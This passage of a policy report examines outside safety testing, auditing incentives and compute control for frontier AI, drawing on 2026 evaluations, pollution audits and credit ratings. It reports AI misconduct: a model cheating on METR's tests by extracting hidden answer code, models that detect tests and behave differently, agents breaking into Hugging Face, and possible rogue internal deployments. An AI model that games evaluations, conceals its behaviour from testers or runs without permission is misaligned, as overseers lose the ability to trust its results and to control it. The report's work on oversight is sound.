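Many of the terms appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on company documents and a survey of developers. The numbers of days come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the initial research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures could be wrong.

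| | Outside tests of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | At most three weeks; SecureBio had eight days | Not published | About seven weeks, starting a month after the model's release |
| Access | Up to a version trained to help with any request, with its reasoning if needed | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | An internal review, survey questions and other unpublished evidence |
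| Who could block publication? | OpenAI, for results from before release | OpenAI, for conclusions that relied on confidential information | Anthropic, for any reason |
| Payment | OpenAI offers it, and some evaluators decline | None, but free use of models | None, but free use of models |
| Could it delay release? | No such power reported | No such power reported | No, the model was already on sale |

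When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, its measure of the model's ability varied more than twentyfold. METR (2026) concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

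OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. METR also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Anthropic had a wider veto over the review of its risk report and still let METR publish serious criticism. The company had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but the lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50 per cent. Anthropic contacted the five people who at first chose a different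 answer, and then reported that no participant thought the model had reached the threshold.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected to the wide range and said that the follow-up messages might have pushed people towards reassuring answers. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR judged the company's evidence inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science.

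That last piece of evidence would not have existed before the launch. METR (2026) similarly acknowledged, in its review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model, that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. If METR had reviewed either report before the model's release, it would have had to decide with less evidence and might well have asked for more time.

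In Emerson's terms, even an unused veto gave Anthropic power over METR, but the company accepted some embarrassment in this case. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

None of these evaluators could hold up a release. A bad result might still delay or stop one if the developer had promised to stop at that point and kept its promise. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

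### When an evaluator declines

In early 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which is the strongest move available to an evaluator. Anthropic had given Apollo one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, with the launch set for 5 February. Apollo decided that it would need to develop further experiments, which would take significant time. Anthropic released the model on schedule and reported in the system card that Apollo had declined.

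The refusal left Anthropic with a missing assessment and a slightly awkward paragraph. Anthropic had its own tests, and both the American and British institutes had examined the model, though miclchen reports that the British team had only three working days. Apollo's list of system cards shows no Anthropic model between February and July 2026. That is weak evidence of a rift, because the list also omits Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released before the disagreement.

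Evaluators might do better by forming the kind of coalition that Emerson described. If they all refused to work for less than an agreed period, a developer could not turn to the least demanding one. They could take that minimum from AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, under which a substantially new system often needs at least 20 business days. But a developer could still hire a firm outside the coalition or publish only its own results. Unless a law or a demanding customer backed the coalition, it would mostly lead to fewer evaluations.

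### What evaluators need

METR takes no payment from AI companies. It says it is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers to run their models. Paying the usual price could be expensive, because an agent may work on a single test for hours and METR repeats tests many times. Some other evaluators do take developers' money. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American and British institutes and METR had no financial ties to it, and did not put Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular in that group. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator that wants a second contract may still avoid annoying its client.

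An evaluator that falls out with a developer can still test its models after release, as any customer can. METR published three reports in 2025 on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without help from either. Evaluators therefore depend on developers most for early access and for anything that customers never see. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement of the organisation's plans, listed companies' willingness to give METR access among the factors that would decide how much auditing it did.

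People usually use a model through an interface that takes in a question and returns an answer. Researchers call tests run this way black-box, because the tester cannot see how the model produces its answer. Black-box tests work well for some purposes, such as finding out whether a model can solve a set of hacking problems, but they are much worse at ruling out rare behaviour.

Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who holds *n* conversations with it has this chance of seeing the behaviour at least once:

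1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A tester who runs 9,000 conversations has a 59 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour, and would need about 30,000 to raise that to 95 per cent. If the developer allows 3,000 conversations a day, running 30,000 takes ten days. A tester who has only three days can run 9,000, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of missing the behaviour.

The formula is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Many recent models can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark, tested in 2026, recognised tests more often than any model it had seen before. If such a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, more conversations will not help. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues for giving evaluators deeper access, including white-box access to the calculations inside the model, so that they can check whether it does the right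 thing for the right reason. The methods for reading those calculations are still imperfect, so this access would improve the evidence but not settle every case.

Evaluators need information from outside the model to answer some questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training data, source code, logs and company documents among the examples. It finds that access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often only through the ordinary interface. Developers can also spoil tests run through that interface by setting low usage limits, changing the model partway through an evaluation, or quietly substituting a weaker version when their computers are busy.

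Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a test loses its value if the developer can record the questions and train the next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any arrangement has to protect both parties. Google DeepMind says that it does not log or keep what evaluators send. OpenAI offers the same on request, but only where technically feasible, and says that it sometimes isn't feasible before a release.

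### Bans, lawsuits and rewards

Testing a model's safeguards requires asking for things the developer forbids. An automated filter cannot easily distinguish a researcher who asks for help with a poison from someone who intends to use it. Evaluators with a contract have permission to make such requests, but academics or journalists without one risk losing their accounts or facing legal claims for breaking the terms of use.

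*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a legal and technical safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from retaliation in court and their accounts from suspension. If the developer decides what counts as good faith, a researcher with unwelcome findings is barely safer than before, so an independent body would have to vet researchers or settle disputes. That body would also have to keep out people who call themselves researchers to get round the safeguards.

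Developers already protect some testers through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws but often require them to stay silent. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and participants in its private programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, and required a similar agreement that covered even the prompts. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, but it expects notice and may withhold the reward after certain disclosures.

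A safe harbour would let more people publish what they find. It would do little for testing before release, because a promise not to sue gives nobody access to an unreleased model.

### How often do developers skip outside testing?

In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that outside evaluators had tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark before release. It found no such testing for xAI's Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Of these five developers, only Z.ai confirmed that it had commissioned no outside tests. The other four published nothing on the subject, so some may have commissioned tests without disclosing them.

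Future of Life Institute (2025) had made the same comparison for eight companies the year before, and found no mention of outside testing for three models: Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Max. Meta has since started using outside testers. A Chinese government institute tested Z.ai's previous model, but Z.ai has apparently stopped using outside testers. xAI may have stopped too, or it may only have stopped answering questions about outside testing. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that unnamed outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but it did not return the 2026 survey.

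Where developers do invite testers, the time is often short:

| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo and the British institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | British institute | 8 days |
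| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | British institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. None of the periods in the table is that long, although METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The figures come from miclchen, who notes that many developers never disclose a duration. The table may therefore not be typical. Google DeepMind, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that one evaluator had Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks.

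Some testing ends after the model's public release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, while its outside testers worked on various versions from early March until late June. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly check the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. An evaluator may therefore have enough time and still test something different from what customers receive.

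Many of these companies had promised more. In 2023, leading developers told the White House that people inside and outside the company would test their models before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies against a rubric covering all the 2023 commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. According to the study, the promises were often vaguely worded and nobody set up a way to monitor them. Testing is only one of the commitments, so a score of 83 per cent is weak evidence of how thoroughly outsiders tested any one model.

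At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such frameworks on several criteria, one of which is whether outsiders repeat the company's tests. OpenAI got 25 per cent on that criterion. Its framework provides for outside evaluation only if the company decides that a release needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI has invited outsiders to test every major model since GPT-4, but it could stop without breaking its own rules.

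### Models that only the company uses

Developers use new models internally before they sell them, so a check tied to release comes too late to cover that period. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after the model was already in broad use inside the company. It had said the same about GPT-5. Meta reports that outside testing of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use began.

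AI agents used inside a company could do harm without any public launch, for example by sabotaging research or copying themselves. They write much of the company's code and may have access to systems that no customer can reach. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work at the company over a long period with the same access as employees.

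From February to March 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, see the model's raw reasoning and ask how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that such agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down.

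The companies had no right to approve the joint report, which gave METR better terms than it had negotiated before. They could remove confidential information about themselves, and any of them could leave without METR telling the public, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then quit. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A cautious reviewer with no such relationships might have made the same cuts, but the customers of an insurer or a bank would probably want to know which company was worst.

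METR (2026) considers regular assessment of a whole company much more promising than checking one model on the day of its release. In October 2026, METR reported that its researchers and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks with deep access to OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents. OpenAI said it had since widened that monitoring.

Evaluators who have a desk at the developer's office, a staff login and help from its engineers are more useful to the developer, since they can find a problem while it is still easy to fix. They also depend more on the developer, so they have more to lose from a quarrel than evaluators who need only an account.

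### Why developers limit access

Delay is expensive for a company racing its competitors. In the invented example earlier, each week of delay cost the developer $20 million, so waiting for 20 business days of testing would cost $80 million. The real cost can be lower, because outsiders can start on an early version while the company finishes its own work. But then they test a different model from the one on sale, as happened with GPT-4. A developer could reduce this problem by sharing several versions as they are ready and leaving only a short check for the last, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

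Security is a better reason for limiting the depth of access than for limiting time. A thief who copied a model's weights could use the model without any safeguards, and every outside organisation with access gives thieves another target. In RUSI (2026), a task force convened by the London defence think tank compared different types of access with the risks they create and looked for ways to reduce those risks. Apollo mentions the possibility of letting evaluators analyse a model's internals without being able to copy them. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that limit what METR's own staff can learn. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

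Developers can also object that outsiders repeat work the company has already done. Irregular, the American and British institutes, another group of testers and OpenAI itself all tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. Apollo concedes that developers know more about their own training than an outsider could feasibly learn, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills, and that one evaluator can spread the cost of those skills over several developers if such assessments become normal.

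Some repetition is also worthwhile. Anthropic had reviewed its February risk report internally, but METR's questions still revealed that the company had misdescribed one of the 16 survey answers on which its main argument rested. A fourth team running similar hacking tests in the same two weeks probably adds less. The evaluators could divide such work among themselves, but at present the developer decides who tests what.

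## Who should choose, license and pay safety auditors?

Evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditor. A rule that requires audits makes auditors indispensable as a group, but each auditor has little power while the developer can hire another. Six American companies have promised to hire safety auditors by the end of 2026, and so far each can choose its own.

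### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure problems get fixed.

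The industry largely wrote these terms itself. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg circulated the draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

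The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the White House's Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 it would have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is softer, as the White House said each company "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

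Most of what would make the audit demanding is still open:

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | Anyone "independent", a word the accord leaves undefined |
| What standard applies? | Each company's own internal standards, though the signatories also plan to agree on shared ones |
| What may the auditor see? | Not specified |
| When must the auditor finish? | No date |
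| Who reads the report? | A committee of the company's board, with no stated duty to publish it or send it to the government |
| What follows a bad report? | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem, but there is no penalty and no duty to delay a model |

The dates are in an awkward order because the companies can hire their auditors a month before the audit standards are due. Each company will also write its own standards. The board committee could meet its January target before the auditor has found anything.

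Press reports on the December meeting do not name an auditor for any of the six companies. A company could keep its promise by naming a third-party evaluator that already tests its models, since the accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. For example, an assessor might agree to examine only a few controls, or might have helped design the controls it examines. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications.

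### Who could do the work?

The dispute over who should audit AI companies began before the accord. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Some of the investigators came from METR, whose spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR had also just hired someone from Anthropic.

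METR's refusal to take developers' money does not settle whether it is independent. The field is small, and the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or live with someone who works at one. Contractors such as Booz Allen and cybersecurity assessors such as Desai's firm have fewer of these ties. But they depend on paying clients, and an expert in company controls may know little about how a model misbehaves. Desai accepts that neither kind of expert is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system.

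Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He tells Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. He also thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because they can receive a million documents and still learn nothing useful.

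Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered part of this in September 2026, when he proposed embedded evaluators of the kind Apollo favours, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary details, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo objects that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise the staff they befriend. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Choosing the evaluators independently would only partly meet these objections, because a government appointee who spent a year at the company could also become friends with its staff.

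### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires many of its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state pollution board. The board certified the auditors and could close a plant that broke emissions limits.

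Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative to this system in a two-year randomised trial. They left 240 plants under the old rules. For another 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors more for accuracy.

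Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited responded by reducing their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, mainly because the worst polluters cut back.

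Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. This suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Certification had not been enough to keep them honest, and licensing may not be enough for AI auditors either.

The researchers changed several things together, so their main comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. To illustrate how payment and rechecking might interact, take an invented case in which an auditor would lose a $4 million contract by truthfully reporting bad results. One report in five is rechecked, and an auditor found to have lied loses $10 million of other work. The expected penalty for lying is 20 per cent of $10 million, or $2 million, which is less than the contract is worth, so an auditor who cares only about money will lie. Rechecks would have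 to cover more than 40 per cent of reports to change that. But if the client cannot end the contract, the auditor gains nothing by lying, and even occasional rechecks are enough to deter it.

Safety audits differ from pollution audits in ways that make the Gujarat system harder to copy. Pollution has a legal limit in agreed units, and a second engineer can repeat the reading. Most AI dangers have no such limit, and two competent teams may disagree because they tried different tests. A factory can slow production on the day of a visit, while a model may adjust its behaviour to the person it appears to be talking to. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found this in August 2026. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers when the user appeared to work at an AI company.

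Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so the researchers could assign auditors to them at random. With six companies and a few qualified audit teams, there are far fewer possible random assignments. Most importantly, the Gujarat auditors reported to a board that could shut a plant down. Under the accord, auditors report to the audited company's own directors, and an honest report may change little if only they see it.

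### Credit ratings before 2008

American finance had already tried a system in which rules made private judgements necessary and the companies being judged paid for them. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, used ratings from a few recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Other rules used ratings to limit what banks, insurers and investment funds could own. Moody's and its rivals had once sold their ratings to investors, but by then they were charging bond issuers.

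In the 2000s banks bundled home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them widely. They could show a planned deal to several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. This was partly because the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But an agency that corrected its model before its rivals did would have lost business.

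A rating was an obligatory passage point for many of these deals, but a particular agency usually was not. In Emerson's terms, the rules made the banks more dependent on the agencies as a group, but each agency stayed weak because the banks could choose among them. Even when a deal needed two ratings, the bank could leave out the strictest of the three main agencies.

Shopping of this kind can work even if nobody lies. Suppose that a developer has weak controls and that each of five auditors, judging honestly and independently, has a 20 per cent chance of approving them. An auditor picked at random will approve the controls 20 per cent of the time. If the developer can sound out all five first, the chance that at least one will approve is

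1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

A developer that learns several auditors' views before hiring one can choose the auditor with the most favorable view and publish that auditor's sincere opinion. This helps the developer less if all the auditors use the same tests and tend to agree, which is one reason for a shared standard.

AI audits are much easier to do without than credit ratings, because no American rule stops a bank or hospital from buying an unaudited model. An auditor who refuses to approve a model today therefore has less effect than a rating agency had in 2006. But an AI auditor's mistakes are harder to detect. Mistakes in ratings eventually lead to unpaid debts, which investors can count. Catastrophes from AI should be rare, so a careless auditor might go for years without an obvious failure and build a good reputation. AI auditors also have very few possible clients. A firm that worked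 for all six signatories on equal terms would lose a sixth of that income if it upset one enough to leave.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious use of private firms in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license private regulators to work out how to achieve them, and require each company by law to buy the services of one. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that competing private regulators would have a reason to invest in better methods.

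The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would come fairly close to this for the largest developers, although the Commerce Secretary would have the final power to suspend a model. In the full proposal, a private regulator would supervise a developer day to day, but the licensing agency would control the checkpoint. The agency could close a lenient regulator or raise the results that all regulators must achieve.

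Without such an agency, companies would move to whichever regulator had the weakest requirements. Competition can make this worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of Fitch, the third large rating agency, in the corporate bond market. As Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. AI companies would likewise choose among a few approved firms, though AI models differ from corporate bonds.

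Hadfield and Clark propose that the government measure results and withdraw licences from regulators that fall short. That is plausible for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure, but a government cannot wait for several engineered pandemics before deciding which regulator was too lenient. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the system was meant to supply.

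Capture could also happen if there are too few private regulators, because a firm that knows the government cannot spare it has less to fear from doing poor work. If only three firms have a licence and each supervises two large developers, withdrawing one firm's licence leaves two of the six developers without a regulator. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of large global audit firms fell from five to four, and American officials later worried about losing another.

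### Graded assurance

Customers could judge audits better if each report showed how deeply the auditor had looked. The 2026 study *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and limited access to private information, so they must take some of the company's claims on trust. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to detect even deliberate deception by the company, but the technology for this is not ready. The study recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

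This scale measures confidence in the audit, and a dangerous company could receive a very thorough audit. Used properly, it deals with Desai's worry that readers will mistake a narrow assessment for general approval. A hospital could refuse to buy from a developer with only a first-level audit, and an insurer could charge that developer more.

Whoever demands a particular audit level controls the checkpoint, whether that is a customer, an insurer or a legislature. The people who define the levels also have power, because a small change in wording could let a company move up a level without giving auditors more access. The companies that signed the accord intend to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they could end up writing the definitions themselves. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can buy the cheapest level and advertise that it has passed an independent audit. It can also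 look for a more lenient auditor at the same level, since two firms with the same access may judge what they find very differently.

### Central assignment and payment

Under an AI version of the Gujarat system, developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would use the fund to hire auditors and assign them to developers. A developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but could not propose a replacement or withhold the levy. The public body would control the checkpoint, but it would still need a legislature or regulator to act on the auditors' findings.

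Congress came close to adopting a similar system for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign the agency that first rated each complex security. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. An industry that cannot defeat such a reform outright can still gain from delay, as the makers of high-risk AI systems did when Europe postponed its checks.

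Central assignment prevents a developer from choosing a favorable auditor, but the developer can still try to influence who gets onto the list. It might also offer auditors jobs later, or obstruct an unwelcome one by answering slowly. Political capture is a larger danger. If the White House ran the pool, it could send the harshest auditors to a company it disliked, and the company would have little chance of proving it if assignments were secret.

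Random selection helps with favouritism on both sides, but it works poorly with so few qualified auditors. Suppose four firms are qualified, but one used to advise the developer and another has just hired the developer's head of safety. Excluding those two for conflicts of interest leaves two firms in the draw, and the developer can prepare for both. Deep access also carries a security risk, which is a reason to keep the list short. Rotating auditors every few years would be more practical than a fresh draw for each model, though each rotation would lose what the old team had learned.

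Rechecking may be the easiest part of the Gujarat trial to apply to AI audits. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests and interviews, chosen without notice. It would need the first team's evidence to be preserved, and ideally a stored copy of the model, because the developer may have changed the one on sale by then. Differences between the teams' results would show which conclusions depend on one firm's judgement, though they would not prove dishonesty.

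### An open market

The accord leaves auditing to a market that anyone may enter, and the developer controls the checkpoint because it picks the auditor and sets the terms. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would keep entry similarly open because it requires no licence for evaluators.

There is a reasonable case for this while the field is young. No licence existed when METR and Apollo began to test models, and an early licensing scheme might have favoured large accounting firms that knew little about AI. Methods are also still changing. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, a standard review of a company's data controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves retesting every three months. A licensing body might have taken years to approve it. The White House official who spoke to Curi thought the companies had the most expertise and should first agree among themselves on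 what they wanted.

Reputation could discipline such a market if buyers could tell good audits from bad ones, but at present most cannot. A careful auditor who spends three months on a job therefore has trouble explaining why it costs more than a two-week review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, calls for rules under the accord partly to protect auditors who do the work properly from cheaper competitors who do not. Auditors have an interest in keeping competitors out, but the history of the rating agencies shows that competition for clients can do real damage.

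Some protections do not need a licensing office. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, to hire the financial auditor, and has barred that auditor from selling the company many other services. The company still pays the auditor, but the executives under review cannot dismiss the auditor on their own. The accord already provides for an independent board committee, which could hire the safety auditor.

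Listed companies must also announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. The six signatories could adopt a similar rule for safety auditors at one of their regular meetings. This would make it harder for a developer to replace an auditor quietly after a bad report. It would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient firm at the start unless the developer also had to name every firm it had approached.

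## Who controls access to computing power, and how is that control avoided?

The US government has the most power over who gets advanced AI chips, because nearly all of them depend on American technology. It uses this power mainly to hold back Chinese companies, and its chip rules do not require anyone to show that a model is safe. Chinese developers avoid the controls in several ways, and have probably gained the most compute by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Safety organisations can advise on the rules but cannot grant or refuse a licence.

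### From lithography machines to data centres

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the densest chips. Chinese factories have to use older machines. They can still make fairly dense chips by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slow and expensive.

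Foundries are factories that make chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher.

Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no foundry. Its chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's own designs provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that South Korea's SK hynix has 50 per cent of that market, South Korea's Samsung has 33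 per cent and the American company Micron has 18 per cent.

Most finished chips go to a few very large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Google therefore needs Nvidia less than its rivals do, but TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

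OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. If one of these suppliers refused a developer, the developer could try another, though moving would take time, whereas there is no alternative to ASML.

The chip supply chain runs through four countries, but American law reaches most of it. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States applies its export controls to goods made abroad if American technology or software went into making them, so it can forbid a Taiwanese foundry from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never granted ASML the export licence it needs to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

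### Why compute suits regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for regulating AI through chips. It argues that governments could use four properties of compute to see who is building advanced AI and to influence what gets built. Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas anyone who has data or an algorithm can copy it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the hours they run. Finally, a few suppliers dominate the main steps of chip production.

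*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, relies largely on satellite photographs of a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the chips inside could use. Estimates of Huawei's sales suggested which chips these were. They estimated that the working buildings had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Outsiders can therefore find a large data centre in satellite photographs, but they may misjudge its capacity by more than a factor of two.

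Critics of fixed thresholds in state laws have pointed out that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues themselves warned that careless controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

### Cloud companies as a checkpoint

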